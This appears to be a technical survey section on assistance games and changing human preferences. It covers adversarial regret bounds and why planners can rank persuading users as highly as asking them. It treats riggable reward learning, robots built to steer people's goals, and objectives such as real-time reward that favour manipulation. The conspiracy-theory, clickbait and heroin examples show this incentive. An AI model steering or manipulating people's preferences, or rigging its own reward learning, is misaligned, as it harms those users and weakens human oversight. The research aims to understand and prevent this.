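### Preferences chosen by an adversary

In all of these results, the preference changes independently of the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* also considers an adversary who picks each preference after seeing every earlier round. The adversary knows how likely each player is to take each action, but not which action they will take. With N ≥ 3 preferences and N − 1 human actions, it can force a regret of at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round, which is one sixth when N = 3.

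The three-drink game shows how the proof works. Whatever the adversary does, there is a drink that the user wants on at most a third of the mornings. A code that leaves out this drink is right on at least two-thirds of the mornings, so the benchmark averages at least 2/3.

The players can't match this because, every morning, there is some drink that they get right with probability at most 1/2. Suppose they get tea and coffee each right more than half the time. Then the assistant must answer one of the two gestures with tea more than half the time, and the other with coffee more than half the time. It therefore answers each gesture with juice less than half the time, and the adversary chooses juice. The players average at most 1/2, so their regret is at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per morning.

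The argument depends on the players making their random choices separately. If they could secretly agree each morning on a random drink to leave out, they would be right two-thirds of the time whatever the adversary chose. The argument also depends on the user having only two gestures, since a user with a third could signal every drink.

The earlier guarantees are for only 63% of the best code's reward, so they contrast less sharply with this result than they seem to. In the three-drink game, 63% of 2/3 is about 0.42, so players who average 1/2 would satisfy such a guarantee. The proof rules out the guarantee only when there are at least five preferences, because 63% of 4/5 is just over 1/2.

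The adversary is also a very unusual person, one who looks for the weak point in the assistant's code every morning and moves the preference there. In ordinary influenced drift, the preference also depends on past play, but in a regular way that an assistant might learn. The lower bound doesn't rule out learning this kind of influence.

### Influence that follows a pattern

Researchers need a different benchmark to study regular influence. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the other side reacts to the learner's choices. Suppose coffee leaves a user wanting no drink the next morning, while tea leaves them wanting tea. If an assistant always serves coffee, any drink would score 0 from the second morning on, so regret stays close to zero, even though an assistant that always served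 tea would have scored nearly 1 a morning.

Policy regret corrects this by comparing the learner's earnings with what the benchmark would have earned if the other side had reacted to the benchmark's own actions. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, because the opponent may punish the first action forever. If the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m rounds, however, the learner can repeat each action for a batch of rounds and judge it by its average result. With a finite list of actions, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves √T even when the learner cannot see the full state, provided that the opponent's memory is again limited, its responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy, and the observations reveal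 enough about the state.

Another model comes closer to a user whose tastes respond to recommendations. A hidden state x moves according to

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + noise

where u_t is the learner's action, B describes its influence, and A determines how long the influence lasts. The reward depends on the action and the hidden state together. The learner does not know A or B, but the influence of each action must fade over time.

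*Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) has the learner try random actions for H rounds and then follow a fixed plan. Over T rounds, the trial period adds about H to the regret, and errors in the resulting plan add about T/√H. Balancing the two gives regret of order T^(2/3). *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to √T by revising the plan after every block of actions. Because the effects of old actions fade, the learner only has to model those of recent ones. But finding the best plan is NP-hard, and the √T guarantee assumes that the learner can solve its planning problem exactly. The tests used only simulated systems.

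Influence that does not fade is harder to handle. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model users whose tastes depend on everything they have chosen before. Even a recommender that knows exactly how tastes develop cannot guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed mixture of menus, because some later rewards require an early choice that it cannot undo. It can achieve T^(3/4) regret against a weaker benchmark, the varied mixes of items that it could bring about from any history. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), older choices affect users' tastes less, and sublinear regret is possible against nearly every mix.

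So an assistant can sometimes learn how it influences a person, especially if the influence fades. But low regret does not mean that the person wanted to be influenced. In Agarwal and Brown's model, the reward belongs to the recommender and may be advertising revenue. In the linear model, the best plan may move the hidden state to wherever rewards are highest, and a learner that does the same has low regret. The main guarantees for assistance games avoid this problem only because they assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the assistant acts.

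## Why asking and influencing look alike to the planner

An assistant that does not know whether a user wants tea or coffee can ask, or it can persuade the user to want coffee. Either way, it then knows what to serve. A planner that maximises expected reward compares the two actions by their immediate penalties and the reward expected from the drinks served afterwards. If both are equal, the planner ranks asking no higher than persuading.

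### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it. Suppose the assistant gives coffee a probability of p. With the usual scores of +1 and −1, its best guess is worth |2p − 1| on average. A truthful answer guarantees the right drink, which is worth 1. The value of the answer is therefore

1 − |2p − 1|

This is 1 at even odds and 0.2 when the assistant is already 90% sure. Information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. At p = 0.9, for example, a gesture that is right 80% of the time has no value for today's choice, because even a gesture towards tea leaves the probability that the person wants coffee at 0.69.

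In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives a short version of the theorem. If U(a) is the utility of action a and o is a possible observation, then

Σ_o P(o) · max_a E[ U(a) | o ] ≥ max_a E[ U(a) ]

The right side is the value of choosing now, and the left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best action for each observation. An agent that looks first could ignore what it saw and take the action it would have taken anyway, which would earn exactly the value on the right. Choosing the best action for each observation can't do worse than that.

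The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also assumes, as Neth spells out, that learning changes neither the available options nor the utility function. The assumption about the utility function may fail for an assistant, because a proposal to book a hotel may change how much the person wants that hotel. Neth adds that an assistant may have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Neth then sets the problem aside, but this is hard to do in an assistance POMDP with influenced drift, because even a question may change θ.

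### Probing and steering at once

Control engineers faced a related problem long before anyone built assistants. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller working with an unfamiliar machine has to use the same actions both to steer the machine and to find out how it responds. He called this dual control. For example, when someone pushes the tiller of an unfamiliar boat, they turn the boat and also learn how sharply it turns.

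In the usual dual control problem, the unknown quantity and the steered quantity are different. For example, a sailor steers the heading without knowing how the helm will respond. With influenced drift, θ is both unknown and steered, so a single action can have both a value of information and a value of control, which is the expected gain from changing θ.

A POMDP planner does not calculate these two values separately. It scores an action a under belief b by

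Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b')

where b' is the belief after observation o. Anything the action does to the assistant's knowledge or to the person's preference enters through b' and the probability of reaching it.

### The ask-or-persuade example

Suppose the user is out of sight, so the assistant gets no free gestures, and tea and coffee are equally likely. Before serving, the assistant may do one of two things:

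- Asking subtracts 0.2 and reveals what the user wants today.
- Persuading subtracts 0.2 and makes the user want coffee from now on.

Asking leaves the assistant certain the person wants coffee half the time and certain they want tea the other half, while persuading always leaves it certain they want coffee. Under real-time reward, a satisfied tea drinker and a satisfied coffee drinker both score 1, so each action is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 today. The tie holds at any p, because persuasion and a truthful answer both raise the value of the morning from |2p − 1| to 1.

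If the user's wish would otherwise stay fixed, asking once or persuading once is enough for ten days, and either earns 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. If the wish switches overnight with probability 0.1, an answer can go out of date. The morning after a question, the old answer is right with probability 0.9, so relying on it is worth 0.8, the same as asking again. Two mornings after a question, relying on it is worth only 0.64. The best plan for asking therefore earns 0.8 a day, or 8 over the ten days, while lasting persuasion still earns 9.8.

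| Action | One day | Ten days, fixed wish | Ten days, switching rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when worthwhile | 0.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Persuade, with lasting effect | 0.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Persuade, after which normal drift resumes | 0.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Drift therefore favours control, and the last row shows that this advantage comes entirely from stopping the drift. If the user goes back to changing their mind at the normal rate, persuasion goes out of date as fast as an answer does, and asking and influencing are tied again. Stopping the drift is worth up to 2 points to the planner over ten days, ten times the penalty for asking a question, and up to 20 points over a hundred days.

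Drift is not the only thing that can break the tie. Suppose tea drinkers are harder to please, so that the right drink scores 1 for a coffee drinker but 0.6 for a tea drinker. On a single morning, asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6, while persuasion is still worth 0.8. More generally, let V*(θ) be what the assistant can earn from a person whose fixed preference it knows to be θ. Then

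Σ_θ b(θ) · V*(θ) ≤ max_θ V*(θ)

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Perfect information is worth the left side. The power to choose the person's preference is worth the right side. At equal cost, then, a planner with that power never has a reason to ask, and usually has a reason not to. The inequality holds only because real-time reward counts a new preference as fully as the old one, and the alternatives in "Which moment's preference should count" change the comparison.

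### The average-belief test

If the planner's model correctly describes how θ changes, it distinguishes the two actions even when their scores are equal.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure today that the user wants coffee. With a switching rate of 0.1, the predicted belief for tomorrow is 0.74. If the assistant asks tomorrow, there is a 74% chance that its belief in coffee will go to 1 and a 26% chance that it will go to 0. The average of the two is 0.74, the same as the prediction. This is true of any observation, however noisy, because averaging Bayes' rule over the possible results gives back the belief that went in:

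Σ_o P(o) · b(θ | o) = b⁻(θ)

Persuasion takes the belief to 1 whatever the user wanted, so the average moves from 0.74 to 1.

A designer can test whether an action influences the preference by comparing the average belief the action will produce with the belief that unassisted drift would produce. The two are equal if the action only gathers information, so a difference means that the action changes the preference. The planner could run this test before acting, since it uses only quantities already in the model. However, the result doesn't affect the Bellman value, which averages V over the possible beliefs, because V is the same whether the planner is certain that the person prefers tea or certain that they prefer coffee.

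The test misses influence that cancels out on average. Suppose a remark makes every tea drinker switch to coffee and every coffee drinker switch to tea. If both preferences are equally likely at first, the average belief stays at 0.5 even though every user's preference has changed. A stricter test would detect this by comparing P(θ' | θ, s, a) with the unassisted transition separately for each θ. Both tests also need an unassisted baseline. This is easy to define when the assistant asks a question but difficult when it stocks the kitchen, because no selection is neutral.

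If the transition model is unknown, the assistant cannot tell asking from influencing. Suppose it asks "Would you like coffee?" instead of "Tea or coffee?", and the wording makes one in five tea drinkers decide that coffee sounds good. If half of users wanted tea, 60% will now say yes. An assistant that assumes questions only reveal preferences will conclude that 60% of its users already wanted coffee. It will serve them coffee, they will enjoy it, and nothing in its records will contradict the conclusion. Even if the assistant expected 50%, the difference could equally mean that the question influenced users or that its initial belief was wrong.

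To separate these explanations, someone has to ask a random half of the users and then compare how both halves behave.

### Questions that change behaviour

Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind. They use the name "question–behaviour effect" for a change in what people do after someone has asked them about it. In one of the studies described by Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. (The students reported their own exercise, so some of the rise may be in the reports.)

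Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24, meaning that people who answered a question differed from those who did not by 0.24 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who answered scored higher than about 59% of those who did not. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviours, and among students.

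Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, were more sceptical. Wood and colleagues had included studies that did not assign people at random, and reported a figure of 0.29 for health behaviour. A review by Rodrigues's group, which covered only randomised trials, had found 0.09. Classifying behaviours more as Wood and colleagues had done raised that figure to 0.14, which explains part of the gap. Both reviews found signs that researchers tend to publish positive results. The one trial in the Rodrigues review with a plan registered in advance found no effect, and neither did two later large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation. A third review, *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, covered 96 studies and found 0.14.

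A single question therefore probably has a small effect on an average person, and for some behaviours it may have none. But an assistant can ask thousands of questions, and a planner can learn which wordings influence people. The experiments used questions that nobody had optimised for influence, so they are weak evidence about how much effect a well-chosen question could have.

It is also unclear what the questions change. One explanation is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, so people act on it more consistently. In the Boltzmann model, that would raise β and leave θ unchanged. It would also explain why, in some studies, questions made people with negative attitudes less likely to do what they were asked about. Another explanation is that people notice a gap between what they do and what they think they should do, and try to close it. Wood and colleagues tested these and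 two related accounts against their data and found little support for any of them.

Questions can also push people towards what is bad for them. *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, by Wilding and colleagues, reports three laboratory studies with 302 participants in total. Asking people about their intentions made them eat more of both healthy and unhealthy snacks.

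### Robots that plan to change people's minds

The influence of questions is usually unintended, but some roboticists have built influence into the plan, using models with the same structure as an assistance POMDP with influenced drift.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues had people steer a robot arm with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said beforehand which bottle they wanted to take first. The researchers gave the robot a reward of 10 for starting with that bottle and 11 for starting with the other, to represent a case in which the robot has better information than the person, who might have chosen a bottle that is too heavy, for example. Each step on which the robot seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the person reduced its reward by up to 0.32, so the extra point offset about three steps of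 disagreement.

In the model, a person who sees the robot heading for the other bottle adopts its goal with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. The robot cannot observe the person's goal or α, so it keeps a joint belief about both. Moving against the joystick is dual control in Feldbaum's sense, because it may change the person's goal and the person's reaction shows how adaptable they are. If they keep pushing the other way, the robot lowers its estimate of α and switches to their goal. Some simulated users with α = 0 began by pushing straight ahead, however, and by the time the robot recognised that they would not adapt, it was so close to its own bottle that it continued towards it.

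In the experiment, 51 people each did the task three times with one of three robots. Of the 16 who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 ended up at the robot's preferred bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the final trial. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. Of the 17 whose robot only helped them reach their own goal, 2 switched. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always went to its preferred bottle, and not significantly less than the one that helped them reach their own goal.

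Nikolaidis and colleagues present this as a way to improve performance while keeping people's trust, which seems reasonable when a bottle really is too heavy. But low trust cannot serve as a warning of this kind of influence, because more than half of the group finished on a goal they had not chosen and their trust ratings did not clearly show it. It is harder to say how far their preferences had changed, since nobody had much at stake in the order of two bottles and some may have just gone along with the robot.

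In *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), the robot influences the person less directly. It slides four coloured blocks across a table, some further than others, and a person stacks them. The robot's reward increases as the tower gets closer to a target order that the person isn't told. A neural network uses the last four rounds to infer how the person reacts to the placement of the blocks and predict what they will build next. For a new person, the robot keeps the movements it has learned and retrains only this model of the person.

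Each of the 18 participants built 35 towers and never learned which tower was the robot's goal. By the end, the robot was steering them towards that tower, including a group whose way of building had not been part of its training. An earlier method never settled on an arrangement of blocks that worked, and often left all four at about the same distance, so people had no obvious one to pick up first. Parekh and colleagues had told each participant which rule to follow, such as building from the top down, so their study shows that a robot can learn to exploit a person's habits. The participants had no preferences about the towers for the robot to change.

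Influence can also wear off. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) first tested a standard method in which an autonomous car predicts how a driver will react and uses that prediction to slow the driver down. The method assumed that people would always react in the same way, but across 36 encounters, 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator learned to ignore or avoid the car.

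Sagheb and colleagues' model has two hidden layers. The first is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second is the rule by which the person changes strategy in response to the robot, and this rule can change too. The robot keeps a belief about both layers and accounts for them when it plans. The researchers show that several earlier methods are simplified versions of this model in which the second layer never changes.

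In the main driving study, 20 people met each of three cars 60 times. The car with the full model slowed drivers significantly more than either the car using the standard method or the one using that method with random noise added to its driving (p < 0.001 for both), and still did so at the end. Drivers found it the hardest of the three to predict. In another study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that was supposed to get across the room quickly. One version earned extra reward for keeping people unsure of its objective so that it could keep control, and it had to back off less than a version without that reward.

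The car's reward was higher when the human drove slowly, while the drivers' own score went up when they made progress. These robots were not designed to serve the people they influenced, so the results are not direct evidence about an assistant rewarded according to θ. They show that current planning methods can find and sustain influence over real people when the model includes that possibility and the reward favors it. Real-time reward can favor influence even if no one intends it to.

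### Learning processes that can be rigged

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a more general account of the problem. They study an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that turns the complete history of what the agent did and saw into probabilities for different reward functions. They define two properties that a designer might want:

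- A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function (or its probabilities), and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in.
- A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does.

The second property applies the average-belief test to a whole course of action. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that the updated beliefs, averaged over the possible answers to a question, equal the original belief.

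The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If both parents would give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them only reveals that answer. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

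Now suppose that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The two careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on which parent the child asks. No fact about the parents then settles which career is right.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded for losing, but it cannot change which colour it will play. Reversing the reward leaves the chances of being rewarded for a white win or a black win at one half each, so the average does not move. The agent reverses it anyway, because losing at chess on purpose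 is much easier than winning.

More strikingly, riggable processes can lead an agent to give up reward under every reward function it might end up with. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, asking her and becoming a banker still scores 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet if both histories are judged by the same reward function, whichever it is, asking the father scores 1 point more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to do this, and that every riggable process would after some relabelling of its reward functions.

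The tea-and-coffee assistant does it without any relabelling. For someone who wants coffee, persuading them and then serving coffee scores 0.8, while serving coffee straight away scores 1. For someone who wants tea, judged by that original wish, the scores are −1.2 and −1. Persuasion is worse for both, whereas asking raises the tea drinker's score from −1 to 0.8. The planner gives asking and persuading the same value, but judging the outcomes by the user's original preference distinguishes them.

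Armstrong and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money (10 points for a banker) and a stethoscope (1 point for a doctor), with the father next to it and the mother further away. It loses 0.1 points per step. The standard agent adopts the career named by whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives each career a weight of one half. The other agent adopts the career the mother *would* name if asked. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

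| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Asks the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

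In the first two rows, both agents have learned in training what the parents would say. In the second row, the standard agent chooses not to ask them. If it does not ask, its reward function gives it half the value of the money, or 4.9 points after the step penalty. If it asked the father, it would become a doctor and score 0.7. Information therefore has a negative value for this agent. Good's theorem rules this out for an ordinary decision-maker, but the theorem fails here because asking changes the utility function.

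### Can an assistance POMDP be rigged?

Armstrong debated this with the AI researcher Rohin Shah in the online exchange *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). Shah argued that an assistance game has a true reward function from the start, and that an optimal assistant's belief about it must obey the rules of probability. Such an assistant cannot expect to push its belief in a chosen direction, so it gains nothing by rigging what it learns.

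Shah's argument assumes that the reward function stays fixed for the whole episode, and it is right in that case. It also holds for independent drift, which the assistant can track but not alter, but it does not extend to influenced drift. An assistant that persuades the user to want coffee has not tricked itself, since its belief that the user wants coffee is correct, but it has changed the user's preference.

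Armstrong replied that a fixed reward function can hide the same behaviour. Suppose an assistant learns that a person refuses heroin when asked beforehand, but asks for more after someone has given them some. If it assumes that people know what they want, it may infer that this person has an unchanging preference for heroin once they have had it. The best policy may then be to give them heroin and keep giving them more, even though θ never changes and the assistant's beliefs are consistent. Shah agreed that a bad prior or a bad update rule leads to bad behaviour, and had meant only that rigging would not be the cause.

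Because of the exchange, calling a preference "fixed" gives a designer no protection by itself. Whether an assistant appears to change θ or only to satisfy it can depend on how much the modeller includes in θ.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to make a learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to an agent. The first is to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can learn but not change. The second is to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, which the agent can write itself. The third is to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

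For the tea drinker, this means scoring every drink by what the user would have wanted without the assistant. Persuasion then achieves nothing, because the unpersuaded user would still have been equally likely to want either drink. Persuading the user and serving coffee is therefore worth −0.2 on average. Asking is still worth 0.8 if the question does not change what the user wants.

The agent in the right-hand column of the table worked this way, with a default policy of walking straight to the mother. That default also made the mother's answer the correct one, so the table shows what each kind of agent does but is not evidence that the counterfactual agent learned the better reward function. An assistant would need a good model of how the person's wishes would have developed without it, but its own influence destroys the evidence for that model. For example, once it has persuaded someone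 to like coffee, their gestures are no longer evidence of what they would have wanted without its influence.

The second remedy is an algebraic correction that the designer adds to the reward function after each action to bring the function's average back to what a default policy would have produced. If the default is to ask, the corrected assistant gives the two preferences equal weight after persuading someone. Serving coffee is then worth 0, and persuasion again earns −0.2.

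With a poor default, however, the corrections can be perverse. Suppose the default is to persuade users to prefer coffee. The corrections must then keep the average reward function after asking equal to the coffee drinker's, R_coffee. When a user says "coffee", the assistant's reward becomes 1.5 R_coffee − 0.5 R_tea, which assigns 2 to a cup of coffee. When a user says "tea", it becomes 0.5 R_coffee + 0.5 R_tea, which assigns 0 to both drinks. The average is correct and the process is unriggable, but the assistant gets the same reward whichever drink it serves to people who ask for tea.

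Even a process that meets the stronger condition, uninfluenceability, may not protect the person. If the fixed reward is the number of times the user smiles, the agent cannot alter the reward function but can still gain by manipulating the user into smiling. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of possible environments, with the same optimal behaviour. In the chess example, there is therefore an uninfluenceable process under which the agent still arranges to lose.

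The most serious drawback of making a learning process unriggable may be weaker human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can affect what those people decide. To avoid that, designers would have to settle almost everything in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and to change later, but do not offer one.

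## Which moment's preference should count

If an assistant persuades a tea drinker to want coffee and then serves it, the coffee satisfies the new preference but not the old one. Carroll and colleagues give a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant may know exactly what she wanted at both times and still not know which request to follow.

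### Why adding θ to the state is not enough

The state of an assistance POMDP includes θ, so the reward function R(s, θ, a) can depend on the person's current preference, but the modeller must still decide which moment's preference to use to score each step. A step begins with one preference, θ_t, and ends with another, θ_{t+1}, and the two may give it different scores. Earlier and later preferences may give scores that differ from both. A modeller who uses the score given by θ_t has chosen real-time reward, perhaps without realizing there were other options.

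The dynamic-reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues makes the choice of preference explicit. It has a joint transition function for the world and the preference, and a separate reward function R_θ for each preference θ. Any R_θ can score any step, including steps at which the person had a different preference. The model can therefore represent what someone thinks today about being manipulated next year and being happy with the result. A dynamic-reward MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every preference the person could reach.

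Once a designer picks a rule for combining the scores, the model is no longer mathematically ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such rule turns the model into an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies, provided the state records the whole history. Real-time reward needs only the current θ in the state, which may be partly why it looks like the default.

### Five objectives and a test

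Let H be the number of steps, and let P₀ stand for probabilities when the assistant does nothing. The table gives five of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | E[ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t) ] | The person at each moment is the one who experiences it |
| Initial | E[ Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t) ] | Changing the person should not change the score |
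| Final | E[ Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t) ] | People often judge better in hindsight |
| Natural-shifts | E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) · R_θ(s_t, a_t) ] | People change anyway, and the score should allow for it |
| Constrained | The real-time objective, using only policies that leave the probabilities of θ_0, θ_1, ... as they are under P₀ | Without influence, real-time reward seems safe |

The constraint in the last row also supplies their definition of influence. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability of at least one path that θ might take, compared with doing nothing. This includes accidental side effects, and influence that the average-belief test does not detect because its effects cancel out on average. An objective creates an incentive for influence if all of its optimal policies influence the person.

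The sixth proposal is a test. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ scores every step, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one θ without doing worse for another. The assistant may influence the person, but only if every version of the person is at least as well off by that version's own standards.

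### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Constant exposure gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 versus 0), but exposure is better over three (100 versus 30), and the gap keeps growing. The next table gives the totals for ten steps.

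| Objective | Do nothing | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 100 | 800 |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial, if Bob starts natural | 100 | −1,000 |
| Initial, if Bob starts influenced | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Natural-shifts | 100 | −1,000 |
| Constrained | 100 | Not allowed |

The final objective is the most permissive, and would favour exposure even if there were only one step. The initial objective protects natural Bob but locks in whatever preferences he started with. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist and then recovers by chance, the assistant exposes him again. Asking him periodically for his current preferences may not help, because influenced Bob would ask for more of the same. Lock-in can also happen without any influence. A user who wanted tea on the first morning would get tea for ever, even if their taste later changed by itself.

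Scoring by the initial preference does not remove the assistant's incentive to change it either. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always falls one short of his target, so he drinks one. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his initial preference but scores −5 a day by his new one.

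Maximizing real-time reward can lead an assistant to influence someone even when both their original and influenced preferences favor doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0 under the original preference, while they score 25 and 20 under the influenced one. Over ten steps, doing nothing yields a total real-time reward of 50. Influencing the person at every step but the last yields 185, because both actions score higher under the influenced preference.

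That policy fails the desirability test, and in Bob's case only inaction passes. The test can also rule out ordinary help. Suppose a tea drinker may switch to coffee without any prompting, and the tea-loving and coffee-loving versions of the user each score the other's drink at −1 whenever the assistant serves it. The coffee-loving version then scores today's tea at −1, so serving tea to someone who wants tea fails the test when compared with serving nothing. To avoid this, the modeller would have to let each version score a drink by what the user wants at the time.

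### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's first exposure loses 110 in reward compared with doing nothing, and each later one gains 90. Carroll and colleagues generalise this result in a theorem about finite models with two preferences, no randomness, and a change that cannot be undone. Suppose that, in the long run, some policy earns more real-time reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the person. This holds however much reward is lost in reaching the new preference, because that loss is fixed while the gain keeps growing with the horizon.

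Planning only one step ahead can be worse than planning further ahead, as clickbait shows. Suppose a trusting reader scores honest news at 5 and clickbait at 8. After one piece of clickbait, the reader is disillusioned for good and scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait first and then news, for a total score of 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 over ten steps. A system that plans two or more steps ahead, and replans at each step, keeps serving news and reaches a total of 50. YouTube became interested in longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in slower ways, such as by building a habit.

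Clickbait is optimal here under both the initial and natural-shifts objectives, whatever the planning horizon. Both score every step by the trusting reader's preference, which gives clickbait 8 because a trusting reader has not yet learned what clickbait is like.

### When the preference is hidden

So far the assistant has known θ at every step. If θ is hidden, the assistant needs a different belief for each objective. It needs the ordinary filtered belief about the current preference for real-time reward, a forecast of the final preference for the final objective, and a belief about θ_0 for the initial objective. Later behaviour is evidence about θ_0 only under an assumed model of drift.

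In the tea-and-coffee example, take an assistant that starts at even odds. A coffee gesture on the first morning raises the probability that the user initially wanted coffee to 80%. If the first gesture the assistant sees comes ten nights later, it raises that probability only to

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8^10 ≈ 53%

An assistant that wrongly assumed a fixed preference would again arrive at 80%. If the assistant had persuaded the user to want coffee in the meantime, the gesture would reveal nothing about θ_0. Asking early is therefore better under this objective. An answer about θ_0 stays valid because θ_0 is in the past, but later evidence is less informative about it.

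The natural-shifts objective has a different problem, because it averages over everything the user might have come to want without influence. Suppose the user certainly wanted tea ten nights ago. With no influence, the chance that they want tea today is about 55%, so the formula scores tea at 0.11 and coffee at −0.11, even if the user has just asked for coffee. The counterfactual remedy of Armstrong and colleagues would instead use what this particular user would want today without the assistant, but the assistant never observes that while it is acting.

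Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate this missing baseline. They write that the ideal baseline would be how preferences develop in someone with access to all content and unlimited ability to process it. Nobody can collect such data, so they instead use how preferences develop under a recommender that chooses at random. They train a neural network on records of what simulated users saw and chose, assuming a Boltzmann-like rule that links choices to preferences. The network predicts how the same users' preferences would have developed under the random recommender.

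A wrong drift model can make influence look like natural change. Suppose users left alone switch between tea and coffee with probability 0.1 a night, but the assistant's habits raise the tea-to-coffee probability to 0.3. In the long run, 75% of its users want coffee, instead of 50%. If a designer estimates "natural" drift from these users' records, the baseline will also predict 75%, and the assistant will satisfy the constraint despite its influence. More data from the same assistant would make the designer more confident in the wrong drift rate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system seems to serve a user's wishes while moving them towards its own ends.

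The learned model in the 2022 study made a milder error of this kind. It scored one influencing recommender at 2.05 by users' natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09, but still ranked it below a recommender trained to avoid influence.

### Influence learned in training

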